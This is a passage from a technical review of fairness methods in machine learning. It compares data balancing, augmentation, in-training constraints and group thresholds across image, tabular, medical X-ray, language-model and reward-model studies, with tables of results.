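| Training photos | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Leakage from true labels | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| The same, with random errors | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Leakage from the model | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
| Amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |
| F1 score (accuracy on the task) | 53.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 33.9 |

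Balancing changed the labels almost exactly as intended. It also reduced leakage from the model by 7 points on COCO but only 2 on imSitu. It didn't reduce amplification on either dataset.

Wang and colleagues think unlabelled features are the cause. Suppose equal numbers of men and women appear in the photos of cooking, but many of those photos also include children. If the dataset has no label for children, researchers can't balance the data for them. The model may learn to associate children with cooking, and because children appear more often with women across the whole collection, it will label too many women as cooking.

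Another of their tests supports this explanation. They blacked out the whole rectangle around each person in the original COCO photos, and leakage from the model was still 64.0%, compared with 58.7% for equally inaccurate labels. On imSitu the figures were 63.1% and 53.1%. With the person hidden, the extra information probably came from the surroundings.

The size of the effect is less certain. The attacker received the model's raw numerical scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels. Scores contain more information, so part of the measured amplification may come from that difference. Balancing removed 73% of the COCO photos, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

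Adversarial training on the original photos worked better than balancing. It cut amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and lowered the F1 scores by only 1 to 2 points. Using it on the balanced photos produced the least amplification of any option, 2.5 and 4.6 points, but also the lowest F1 scores, 39.0 and 30.4.

### Combinations of labels

Even labelled features are hard to balance, because a dataset balanced for each label can still be skewed for two labels together. In imSitu, photos of people unloading things and photos taken indoors both show mostly men, but photos of people unloading things indoors show mostly women, often with laundry or dishes.

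Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, created this pattern in images of handwritten digits. They split the digits at random into two groups and turned some of the corner pixels white. Each individual corner was white equally often in both groups, but 80% of the images in which both left corners were white belonged to group 1. In the trained model's predictions, that share rose to 92%. For images in which the bottom left and top right corners were white, it rose from 80% to 99%. Measures of one corner at a time showed no amplification.

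Balancing every combination is rarely practical. Zhao and colleagues worked with 52 kinds of object in COCO, which make 1,326 possible pairs and 22,100 possible triples. Most of these will appear in few photos or none.

Their results on real photos are harder to interpret. They duplicated COCO photos until each object was balanced, then compared each object's association with gender in the training labels and in the model's predictions. The average change was 5.5 points for single objects and 21.9 points when they included combinations of objects. These averages ignore direction, and when increases count as positive and decreases as negative, the second becomes −16.3, so most of the change was towards weaker associations. Rare combinations may account for some of this, since a combination that appears in only one training photo has a 100% association with that person's gender. The digit experiment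 is therefore better evidence that models exploit combinations.

Zhao and colleagues also compared several remedies on the original photos, using the same measure, which ignores direction. Duplicating photos reduced the average change slightly, from 14.5 to 14.0 points on COCO and from 37.5 to 35.8 on imSitu. Data repair, a more sophisticated resampling method, reduced it to 16.2 on imSitu but increased it to 17.2 on COCO. Adversarial training, which had done well in the earlier experiment, made the result slightly worse on both datasets.

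### A hidden cue in balanced data

In the digit experiment, the white corners were labelled, so a careful developer could have found the pattern. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, planted an unlabelled cue. They took COCO photos with and without a sink, 288 for each combination of gender and sink, so gender and label were exactly balanced. Then they marked some of the photos by setting one pixel to a fixed value that helped identify the class. They marked more of the men than the women among photos with a sink, and more of the women among photos without one. The marking rates differed by 5 to 20 percentage points.

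The trained model classified about 55% of unmarked test photos correctly and 71% to 75% of marked ones, so it had learned to use the pixel. Its answers also depended on gender, although the labels didn't. When the marking rates differed by 5 points, gender predicted the model's answers 18% better, on the scale Tokas and colleagues used, than it predicted labels that were as inaccurate as those answers. When the rates differed by 20 points, the figure was 32%.

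This confirms that an unlabelled cue can bring bias back into balanced data. It probably exaggerates the size of the effect, because the model had learned very little about real sinks and so had little to rely on besides the pixel.

In a related test, Tokas and colleagues gradually masked the people in a balanced set of COCO photos and had models identify their gender. As the people disappeared, the models relied more on the background. In one example, the model increasingly focused on skis and ski poles, which weren't among the labelled objects. Amplification also rose on the measure they proposed, but the leakage measure from the earlier photo experiment stayed close to zero. Their models and choice of objects were different, so this doesn't refute the 10-point result, but it suggests that the figure depends heavily on the details of the test.

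The same problem can appear in tabular data. Tokas and colleagues balanced COMPAS, a dataset of people arrested in the United States, to include 874 people for each combination of race (Black or white) and outcome (arrested again within two years or not). A decision tree then predicted the outcome from age, number of prior offences and three counts of juvenile offences.

| | White | Black | Gap |
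|---|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, original data | 41.6% | 55.8% | 14 points |
| Predicted to be, original data | 44.6% | 51.3% | 7 points |
| Arrested again, balanced data | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 points |
| Predicted to be, balanced data | 34.5% | 45.8% | 11 points |

Balancing removed the gap from the labels, but the gap in the predictions grew from 7 to 11 points, probably because features such as the number of prior offences still act as proxies for race. This result comes from a single decision tree, so the increase may not be typical.

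Balancing should work when no such proxies remain. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created that situation in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* by turning randomly chosen images in each class into negatives, with light and dark reversed, and treating negatives and ordinary images as two groups. Nothing else distinguished the groups. When negatives were equally common in both classes, the models did not amplify bias. When negatives were somewhat more common in one class, the models consistently amplified the difference, and amplification generally grew with the imbalance until the imbalance was nearly complete. Partial balancing can therefore reduce both the bias in the data and the bias the model adds.

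The result for exactly balanced data is weaker than it looks, because the measure Hall and colleagues used counts changes in the direction of the existing bias. Tokas and colleagues point out that it gives zero whenever the data are balanced. But the design still supports the conclusion, since a randomly chosen negative gives the model no basis for changing its answer. Hall and colleagues also found that bias is amplified mainly when the group is easier to recognise than the correct class, which helps explain why a single pixel or a child in a kitchen can influence a model so much.

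### Synthetic chest X-rays

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether generated images can remove a planted correlation. Both trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

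Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, planted a correlation between effusion and sex in CheXpert, a collection of 187,000 X-rays. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men in the training data were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They trained image generators on the biased data and generated one synthetic X-ray for every real one, with the proportions reversed, so that the combined training set was balanced. The test X-rays kept their original, unbiased proportions.

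They compared six kinds of synthetic image. Half were altered versions of real X-rays and half were entirely new. For each of these, they tried three rules for what else should change along with the patient's sex or diagnosis:

- In the deterministic version, all other variables stay fixed.
- In the undirected version, every statistically associated variable can change too. A change in diagnosis can therefore change the patient's age.
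- In the causal version, only the effects of the changed variable can change. An effusion can shrink the lungs, for example, but can't make someone older.

With every training image labelled, the classifiers had the following AUCs, averaged over three runs.

| Bias level | No augmentation | Worst of the six | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no correlation) | 91.4% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| 0.8 | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
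| 0.9 | 85.1% | 83.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.95 | 81.8% | 82.2% | 84.3% |

The best method improved on no augmentation at every bias level. It also did so every time when Ibrahim and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels for only 20%, 10%, 5% and 1% of the images. On average across all 21 settings, each of the six methods raised AUC by between 0.9 and 3.4 points, although some methods did worse than no augmentation in a few settings.

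These gains made up for only part of the loss caused by the bias. At a bias level of 0.95, AUC was 9.6 points lower than without a planted correlation, and the best augmentation recovered 2.5 of those points. It recovered about a third of the loss at 0.8 and about a quarter at 0.9. Some of the improvement was also unrelated to the planted bias. The largest gain, from 78.3% to 87.2%, came at a bias level of 0.5 with 1% of the images labelled, where there was no planted correlation to remove. The synthetic images presumably helped there by adding variety.

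Augmentation failed almost completely at a bias level of 1, where every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. Altered X-rays made under the causal rule raised AUC only from 50.3% to 52.7%. The training data contained no men with an effusion, so the generator could not separate the signs of disease from the signs of sex.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained classifiers on biased CheXpert data with 10% of the labels and tested them on MIMIC, a separate collection of X-rays. All six methods both raised AUC, from 87.3% to between 89.0% and 89.7%, and reduced the gaps between groups. The gap between the sexes fell only from 2.1 points to about 1.9 or 2.0. The gap between the best and worst age groups fell more, from 8.7 points to between 5.2 and 7.7, even though the augmentation wasn't designed to address age.

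The undirected methods were the least effective at reducing the age gap. Effusions are more common in older patients, and these generators had learned that association, so they tended to make healthy patients younger and patients with effusions older. The synthetic images balanced diagnosis by sex but reproduced the correlation between diagnosis and age.

The other study, *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026), measured how much classifiers relied on a planted shortcut, the direction of the X-ray beam. The beam usually passes from back to front in patients who can stand, and from front to back in those who have to lie down. Beam direction isn't a protected attribute, but a classifier can use it as a shortcut in the same way as sex.

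The bias level is the share of effusion cases that Xing and colleagues assigned to the back-to-front view. At the highest level, 0.95, 81% of the back-to-front images in the training data showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back images. They tried three kinds of augmentation, each of which doubled the training set. One duplicated images from the rarer combinations of view and diagnosis. Another made standard changes such as cropping and rotating. The third added counterfactuals, which were the same X-rays redrawn from the other view. To measure the model's reliance on the shortcut, they redrew each test image from the other view and counted how often the model's diagnosis changed.

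| | Changed, bias 0.50 | Changed, bias 0.75 | Changed, bias 0.95 | AUC, bias 0.95 | AUC gap between views, bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 70.3% | 8.4 points |
| Duplicates | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 73.4% | 3.0 points |
| Standard changes | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 71.4% | 3.6 points |
| Counterfactuals | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 71.2% | 7.1 points |

Of the three methods, only counterfactuals removed most of the reliance on view. Duplicates increased that reliance at the two lower bias levels. At the highest level, only 31 front-to-back training images with an effusion were available to duplicate.

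Counterfactuals made little difference on the other measures. AUC at the highest bias level rose by less than a point, well within the variation between runs, and stayed far below the 84.1% that the classifier reached without augmentation at the lowest bias level. The AUC gap between the two views shrank only slightly. Duplicates appeared to cut it by more than half, although the gap without augmentation also varied widely between runs. A developer would therefore choose counterfactuals over duplicates if they measured reliance on the shortcut, but not if they measured the gap in AUC.

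Errors in the counterfactuals may have limited the gain in AUC. When Xing and colleagues used the main version of their generator to change the view, a separate classifier detected the original diagnosis in only 73% of the resulting images. The classifier will have misclassified some of the rest, but others may no longer have matched their labels.

This generator also had an advantage over the ones trained on biased data, because its initial training on CheXpert added information from outside the classifier's small, biased training set. Xing and colleagues tested the classifiers with a different version of the generator, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by adapting to one generator's quirks. But the two versions are closely related, so this may not rule out the problem entirely.

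### Planted label errors

In the X-ray experiments, the researchers changed which patients were in the training data but left their diagnoses unchanged. Wrong labels, which augmentation usually copies, are harder to study because measuring the damage requires correct test labels. Researchers can instead start with labels they trust and corrupt only the ones used for training, as Ceccon and colleagues did with the Adult income data.

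*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses this design to test whether fairness and accuracy can improve together. Its method represents an assumption about the bias, such as "30% of the positive labels in this group are wrong", as a small probabilistic program and accounts for it during training. On synthetic data with increasing label bias, the resulting models, when tested on correct labels, came close to the study's upper baseline on both accuracy and the gap between groups. The other fairness methods tested generally closed the gap but were less accurate.

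The method had the correct error rate for those results, which a bank wouldn't normally know. *ProbLog4Fairness* suggests estimating it from a limited sample that also has correct labels.

Methods that don't model label errors can fail even when they act during training. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studies models that outline objects in images, and adds label bias by shrinking some of the training outlines. On a dataset of faces, fairness penalties, adversarial training and a method that aligns the groups' internal features gave little or no improvement. Only one method, SCD, consistently reduced the true gap at both levels of bias tested on the faces.

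The study also checked a tool for finding wrong labels. When it compared the model's outlines with correct ones instead of the shrunken ones, the bias became much clearer and the apparent type of error reversed. The model had learned to draw outlines that were too small, which was visible only in comparison with the correct outlines.

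## Head-to-head comparisons of the three stages on real datasets

Tests with planted biases can show how a method fails, but a bank also needs to know which method works best on real data. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and found that setting a separate threshold for each group, a form of post-processing, did at least as well as every other method they tried. They argue that two errors had made post-processing look worse than it is.

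### Two errors in earlier comparisons

One error in these comparisons is holding methods to different fairness limits. Post-processing usually closes the gap between groups completely, because the standard algorithm does that and popular software offered no looser version. Pre-processing and in-processing methods usually leave some of the gap, so they lose less accuracy.

In the loan example, exact equalized odds lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.4%. A rival method with 83% accuracy and a 5-point gap would look more accurate than post-processing, but only because it was allowed a gap. If the bank also accepts a 5-point gap, it can keep A's threshold and choose a slightly lower one for B, which might approve 96 of B's 120 creditworthy applicants and 46 of the other 280.

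| | Accuracy | Largest gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.6% | 15 points |
| Group thresholds, no gap allowed | 82.4% | 0 points |
| Group thresholds, 5 points allowed | 84.0% | 5 points |
| Rival method | 83.0% | 5 points |

The looser limit also removes the need for a coin toss. Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap.

The other error is to start from different models. A researcher might build a new training method on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and is usually very accurate on tabular data, and then compare it with post-processing applied to a weaker model. The result would reflect differences between the underlying models more than differences between the fairness methods.

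Cruz and Hardt's solution, unprocessing, reverses the effect of a fairness method. They take the rival model's scores, ignore fairness, and choose the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy. Suppose this raises the rival's accuracy from 83% to 84%. The bank's original model reaches 84.6%, so its scores are better, and Cruz and Hardt hypothesize that it will also be more accurate at every permitted gap. If unprocessing had raised the rival to 86%, the rival's advantage would come from its scores, and the bank could apply group thresholds to those instead.

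### What 11,000 models showed

On each dataset, Cruz and Hardt used four ordinary kinds of model, alone and with five fairness methods. That made 20 combinations, and they tried 50 random settings of each. They then followed four steps:

1. Train all 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Unprocess every model on another 20% and pick the single most accurate one, without considering fairness.
3. On the same 20%, find that model's best group thresholds for each permitted gap, in steps of one percentage point.
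4. On the last 20%, compare the results with the 1,000 models as originally trained.

Five of the datasets came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. The tasks included predicting income, employment and health insurance. Cruz and Hardt ran each task with four racial groups and again with two, which made ten scenarios. The eleventh used a survey of medical spending with about 49,000 records.

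In all 11, the thresholded model matched or beat every other model, within the margin of error. The best of the other methods were two kinds of in-processing, Agarwal and colleagues' game and a version of gradient boosting with fairness constraints. The pre-processing methods did worst. Learned fair representations could achieve small gaps, but only by losing a lot of accuracy. The game took 10 to 100 times as long to train as ordinary gradient boosting, while the program that sets the thresholds usually took a few seconds.

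Cruz and Hardt did not test augmentation. Their two pre-processing methods, learned fair representations and a tool that removes correlations with the protected attribute, edit existing records without adding new ones.

With four racial groups, the winning model was plain gradient boosting on two of the five census tasks, gradient boosting with the correlation remover on two others, and gradient boosting with the grid-search version of Agarwal and colleagues' method on the fifth. In the last three cases, the winning system technically combined two stages. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the fairness method must have helped by producing more accurate scores, since unprocessing removes its effect on the thresholds. But the best of 1,000 models could have won partly by chance, so this is weak evidence for combining methods.

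The overall result fits the theorem that post-processing is optimal when it starts from a perfect score, since gradient boosting trained on a million records probably comes close to producing one. Smaller datasets are a harder test, and the medical survey had by far the widest margins of error. Even the smallest census task left about 120,000 people for setting thresholds, while a bank with 1,000 past applicants would have only 200 under the same split.

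Cruz and Hardt measured only equalized odds, used only tabular data, and treated the recorded labels as correct.

### Does the stage itself matter?

For some simple models, in-processing and post-processing turn out to be the same thing. Ţifrea and colleagues prove this as the basis for FRAPPÉ, their method of adding a learned correction to a model's score. Linear regression shows why. Let f₀ be the linear model with the smallest squared error on the training data. For any other linear model f,

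Σ(y − f(x))² = Σ(y − f₀(x))² + Σ(f(x) − f₀(x))².

The first term on the right is fixed once f₀ has been trained. In-processing, which minimises prediction error plus a fairness penalty, therefore gives the same model as FRAPPÉ, which stays close to f₀ while reducing the same penalty. Ţifrea and colleagues prove the equivalent result for logistic regression and related models. The proof requires the correction to be as flexible as the original model.

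The equivalence also roughly held in experiments with neural networks. Ţifrea and colleagues made FRAPPÉ versions of four in-processing methods, which together targeted equal opportunity, demographic parity and equalized odds. These versions had about the same trade-offs between fairness and error as the originals, even though the corrections were linear and the networks had three layers.

They also compared FRAPPÉ with FairProjection, a strong earlier post-processing method that applies a different adjustment to each group. Starting from random forests, FRAPPÉ could reduce the average equalized-odds gap by a further 32% to 53% on four datasets, while increasing error by at most 2%. If the scores were perfect, a correction would gain nothing from the rest of a person's file. The improvement therefore suggests that the scores were imperfect, and that a correction using the whole file could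 partly compensate for their flaws.

Pre-processing has no such equivalence, and it does slightly worse in the direct comparison. In January 2026, Sohn and colleagues tested their pre-processing method on Adult and two census tasks with five kinds of model. Its trade-offs were generally a little better than those of four other pre-processing methods. Two of the four create new examples, FairTabGAN by generating synthetic records and MultiFair by interpolating between people from different groups. FairTabGAN lost more accuracy in most cases, and MultiFair covered a narrower range of gaps. Reweighing did well with gradient boosting but worse with the other models, and it has no setting to control the size of the gap.

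Sohn and colleagues then compared their method with two in-processing methods, Agarwal and colleagues' game and a neural network with a fairness penalty. Both had slightly better trade-offs, which Sohn and colleagues expected because in-processing optimises the final model directly. The comparison covers only demographic parity, but it suggests that creating new examples is not the most efficient way to reach it on data like these.

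Their method also affects deployment more than the term "pre-processing" implies. A converter alters the training data, and every new record has to pass through the same converter before the model can make a prediction. Because the converter uses the person's group as an input, a company that bought the corrected data would also need the converter and each applicant's group. Sohn and colleagues acknowledge that this could complicate sharing corrected data.

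### Models trained on private synthetic data

Post-processing faces a harder test when a model's scores are far from perfect. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) set up such a test in *Where to Intervene?* by training models on synthetic records generated with differential privacy. This guarantees that changing any one person's record would barely affect the generator's output. The guarantee requires random noise, which distorts the data, and stronger privacy requires more noise.

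Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight fairness methods: three pre-processing, two in-processing and three post-processing. They used four datasets (Adult, COMPAS, Utah incomes and an artificial one), three kinds of model and 12 levels of privacy, and repeated everything 20 times. All the final tests used real records. On average, the fairness methods changed the gaps between groups as follows.

| Gap between groups in | Average change | Comparisons in which the gap shrank |
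|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
| Approval rate | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | +2.0 points | 40.0% |

To compare the stages, they combined accuracy and the gap into one score,

√(½(1 − accuracy)² + ½ gap²),

where lower is better. They also calculated a version with another measure of predictive performance in place of accuracy. For every run, they took the best method from each stage. Post-processing beat pre-processing in 73% of comparisons and in-processing in 79%, by average margins of 0.020 and 0.029. For a model that is 80% accurate, a margin of 0.020 is the difference between an 11-point gap and no gap. These figures assume that the developer knows which method in each stage will turn out best, which a bank would not.

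Angelozzi and Arcolezi think post-processing did well because the other methods had to learn their corrections from noisy data. A model that meets a constraint on synthetic records may not meet it on real ones. Post-processing had the advantage of setting its corrections on a separate sample of real records. But it still did better when the researchers replaced that sample with private data, and when they tuned the in-processing methods more carefully.

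The ranking of stages doesn't show the large differences between methods. Reject-option classification and the equalized-odds correction were the most reliable. A third post-processing method, designed to keep scores meaningful as probabilities, gave inconsistent results. Agarwal and colleagues' game narrowed the gaps moderately with little loss of accuracy, but its grid-search version made almost no difference. Learned fair representations nearly eliminated the gaps but greatly reduced accuracy. On COMPAS they sometimes erased one of the two labels, so no model could be trained.

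### When group thresholds backfire

Post-processing sometimes fails to narrow the gap, even when used only for that purpose. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied ThresholdOptimizer, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, to 21 model-dataset pairs. The datasets covered criminal justice, income, law school, consumer and farm loans, healthcare and education.

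With demographic parity as the goal, the tool narrowed the gap in only 9 of the 14 pairings that started above 20 points. Five of the 14 use the same law school data, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be. The gap widened in three of the four pairings that started below 5 points, but the increases were small. The largest was from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

All five failures at the high end seem to come from how Narla set or measured the thresholds, and four involve very small groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. Because the reported gap was the difference between the highest and lowest groups, one person could determine it. With logistic regression on COMPAS, the gap appeared to widen from 54.5 points to 71.4. When Narla left out groups of fewer than 30 people, it instead narrowed from 38.5 points to 18.7.

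The fifth failure was a random forest trained on the records of 395 students. The forest had memorised its training records, so its scores for them were unrealistically accurate, and thresholds based on those scores worked badly for new students. The gap widened from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla set the thresholds on records that the forest had not seen, the gap fell to 0.7. Logistic regression and gradient boosting, which memorise less, improved less with separate data than with the training data in all four cases tested, perhaps because setting records aside left fewer for training.

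The loss of accuracy also varied. On the law school data, three models each closed about 96% of the gap. Gradient boosting lost 15.9 percentage points of accuracy and logistic regression 14.8, but the random forest lost only 1.0. Narla warns that the tool also switched from maximising ordinary accuracy to maximising balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight. Some of the loss may therefore be unrelated to fairness.

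### Language models against conventional methods

Some developers now use a language model instead of a conventional model to make predictions. They turn each record into a sentence and put a few labelled examples in the prompt. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of these prompting methods with eight conventional fairness methods. The prompting methods were mostly tested on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini. The comparison used Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of credit-card customers, with two protected attributes for each.

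The conventional methods were better on average. Their accuracy was 11% higher in relative terms, and their gaps were 48% to 60% smaller, depending on the measure. GPT-4o-mini did worst on COMPAS, where its true positive rates differed by 78 points between racial groups when it was prompted without examples, compared with 24 points for ordinary models with no fairness method. But prompting could also work well. On COMPAS by sex, 16 examples balanced by group and label reduced the gap to 2.6 points with an accuracy of 64.0%. The best conventional method had a gap of 2.5 points and an accuracy of 60.9%.

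Li and colleagues repeated the test on Adult with four stronger models, including GPT-5. The conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons. Newer language models may do better, but a prompt with 16 examples still omits nearly all of a dataset of 48,842 people. Fine-tuning a language model on all the training data helped, but did not make it significantly fairer than the conventional methods.

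Earlier studies had reported better results for prompting. Li and colleagues attribute those results to artificial test sets that had equal numbers of people in every combination of group and label. When they switched from a balanced sample of 512 people to a random one, the average gap in approval rates rose by 138% and the gap in true positive rates by 50%.

The first increase is predictable, because giving both groups in the test set the same base rate removes the part of the approval gap that comes from different base rates. The second is more surprising, because the mix of people in a sample shouldn't affect the true positive rate within each group. Noise may explain part of it. A balanced sample of 512 contains 128 high-earning women, but a random sample of the same size from Adult contains about 19. With so few, the measured gap varies widely by chance, and because studies ignore its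 direction, that variation makes the average gap larger.

### Who gains and who loses

The gap between groups can shrink while results get worse for everyone. In Narla's data on consumer loans, gradient boosting predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. ThresholdOptimizer brought that ratio to 0.97, almost equal. But the model had flagged under 4% of borrowers before the change, and afterwards it flagged about 40% in every income group, although only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted.

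A lender that rejected everyone flagged would therefore turn away many more borrowers than before, both poor and rich. This is an extreme case of levelling down. The absolute gap was already small and fell only from 2.4 points to 1.8. The tool's switch to balanced accuracy probably caused much of the increase in flagged borrowers, but reporting only the ratio would have made the change look like a success.

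Sohn and colleagues' experiment on face photographs had more mixed results. They trained a classifier to recognise blond hair and used their converter to bring it closer to equalized odds between men and women. With the strongest setting, the averages over five runs changed as follows.

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people labelled blond | 66.3% | 78.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
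| Other people labelled not blond | 96.2% | 91.2% | 88.2% | 88.4% |

The correction halved the gap for blond people, from 28 points to 14, mainly because the classifier recognised more blond men. It also reduced the gap for everyone else from 8 points to 3, but almost entirely because the classifier made more mistakes about men.

The classifier probably became less accurate for men overall. Its accuracy rose 12.1 points on blond men but fell 5.0 points on other men, so it makes more mistakes about men in total unless more than 29% of the men are blond, and blond men are rare in this dataset.

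Mitigation is therefore not zero-sum. In the loan data, the correction flagged more people in every group, and among blond people in the photographs, men gained far more than women lost. The results also depend on how large a gap between groups is allowed. Cruz and Hardt point out that strict equalized odds can hold every group but one below its best achievable accuracy, because the model must make some decisions at random. In their example, allowing a 5-point gap moved every group closer to its best result and removed the randomness.

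### What changes the ranking

No stage performs best on every dataset. The table shows which conventional method left the smallest gap in true positive rates on each of Li and colleagues' six tasks.

| Task | Gap with no method | Smallest gap | Method | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 9.6 points | 2.8 points | Correlation Tuning | Pre-processing |
| Adult, race | 7.7 points | 2.1 points | MAAT | Ensemble |
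| COMPAS, sex | 22.1 points | 2.5 points | Equalized-odds correction | Post-processing |
| COMPAS, race | 23.6 points | 2.2 points | Equalized-odds correction | Post-processing |
| Credit cards, sex | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | Correlation Tuning | Pre-processing |
| Credit cards, age | 3.0 points | 0.7 points | Adversarial debiasing | In-processing |

Correlation Tuning adjusts the statistical link between the protected attribute and the label in the training data. MAAT averages the predictions of two models, one trained for accuracy and one for fairness. Each result is an average over three random splits of the data, so the smallest differences may not be real. The credit-card data had hardly any gap to close.

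The choice of groups can also leave only a small gap for a method to correct. In Cruz and Hardt's income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 points with four racial groups and 16 points with two. On two other tasks with two groups, the gap was below 1 point before any correction.

The ranking of methods can reverse when the fairness measure changes. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, reject-option classification and adversarial debiasing did best on demographic parity, cutting the gap in approval rates from 18.1 points to 3.6 and 4.8, respectively. They did worst on equal opportunity, widening that gap from 9.6 points to 15.7 and 21.8.

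Comparing methods with different limits on the permitted fairness gap still distorts results, three years after Cruz and Hardt described the problem. In Li and colleagues' results for COMPAS, the equalized-odds correction lowered accuracy from 64.6% to about 61%, while Correlation Tuning, a pre-processing method, lost almost no accuracy and left gaps of about 5 points. This difference may not show an advantage for pre-processing, because the correction aimed for complete equality. It also changed yes-or-no decisions, which usually lowers accuracy more than adjusting thresholds on scores. Thresholds with a permitted gap of 5 points might have done as well as Correlation Tuning.

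Tuning affects the result too. Cruz and Hardt tried 50 settings of every method, while the 2026 comparisons mostly kept the default settings. Models trained under a constraint ended up with widely varying gaps, so a developer may need many training runs to reach a target gap, whereas group thresholds need only one good model. This favours post-processing most when training takes a lot of compute.

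Finally, the ranking depends on who can use group labels and when. Cruz and Hardt's thresholds and Sohn and colleagues' converter need to know every new applicant's group, while Agarwal and colleagues' game and FRAPPÉ do not. A US lender that avoids separate thresholds for legal reasons would therefore choose mainly between in-processing and corrections like FRAPPÉ. In Ţifrea and colleagues' experiments, FRAPPÉ did better than in-processing when group labels were scarce.

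## Tests on pre-trained language and vision models

In most of the comparisons so far, the developer had all the data the model was trained on. This is rarely true of large language and vision models. A company like Google or Meta first trains the model on an enormous collection of text or images, which is called pre-training, and other developers then adapt it to their own tasks. A bank that used one of these models to read loan applications couldn't rebalance the web pages used in pre-training. The bank could add augmented examples only during fine-tuning, when it trains the model further on a much smaller dataset of its own.

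Removing bias through augmentation is harder with a pre-trained model, because the model may already associate gender with creditworthiness and the new examples have to undo that association. Training from scratch on balanced data only has to prevent the model from learning it.

### Swapping gendered words

Early results for counterfactual data augmentation were good, partly because Lu and colleagues barely faced this problem in 2018. They could augment all the text used to train their two coreference models for the task. Only the models' word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, came from earlier training.

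Lu and colleagues measured bias by putting occupations into sentences such as "The doctor ran because he was late". They recorded how much the model's score for linking the occupation to the pronoun changed when they replaced "he" with "she". Augmentation cut the average change by 66% in one model and 68% in the other, and accuracy moved by no more than 0.2 points.

In a small language model, swaps that followed Lu and colleagues' rules for grammar and named people cut the bias by 46%, while cruder swaps that ignored those rules cut it by 85%. The cruder swaps had an advantage because the researchers used the same method to create the test sentences.

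In February 2026, Parihar and colleagues tested augmentation on pre-trained models. They fine-tuned five small models on news commentary with the gendered words swapped, and compared this with their own version, in which a larger model rephrases each swapped text. Their main test, StereoSet, gives a model a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical completion of a text and measures how often it picks the stereotype. A score of 50% means it picks both equally often. A second score measures language ability as the share of cases in which the model picks a meaningful completion over a meaningless one.

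| | BERT, stereotype chosen | BERT, language score | GPT-2, stereotype chosen | GPT-2, language score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| Plain augmentation | 58.6% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
| Context-aware augmentation | 57.8% | 78.7% | 56.1% | 75.3% |

Rephrasing avoided most of the damage that plain swaps did to the models' language. But even the better method removed only about a fifth of BERT's preference for stereotypes and about half of GPT-2's. The models date from 2018 and 2019, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

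The same comparison shows that a stereotype score can be misleading by itself. INLP, a method that removes information about gender from a model's internal representations, brought BERT's stereotype score to 49.2%, almost perfect. But BERT's language score fell to 50.3%, about what random guessing would achieve, and random guessing also produces a near-perfect stereotype score.

Parihar and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on three practical tasks and compared how the models treated men and women. Context-aware augmentation did better than the plain version in one of the six cases and about equally well in the other five.

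### Correcting a reward model

Augmentation can also correct reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, so a bias in the scores can spread to the chatbot. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied preferences for answers that are long, formatted as lists, full of jargon, flattering or vague. These are biases of style rather than biases between groups of people.

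They took pairs of answers in which neither had the feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the worse answer to add it. They then trained the reward models to prefer the better answer to the rewritten one. After this training, the models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 32.5% of comparisons, down from 39.4%. The average difference between how often models and people preferred the answer with the feature fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

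Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The original models preferred lists about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so the training overcorrected.

Every synthetic example here counted against the feature, so more training could push a model's preference past the human level. A gender swap is less likely to have this problem, because "he" and "she" appear in the same contexts in the combined data.

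### Whether the bias comes back

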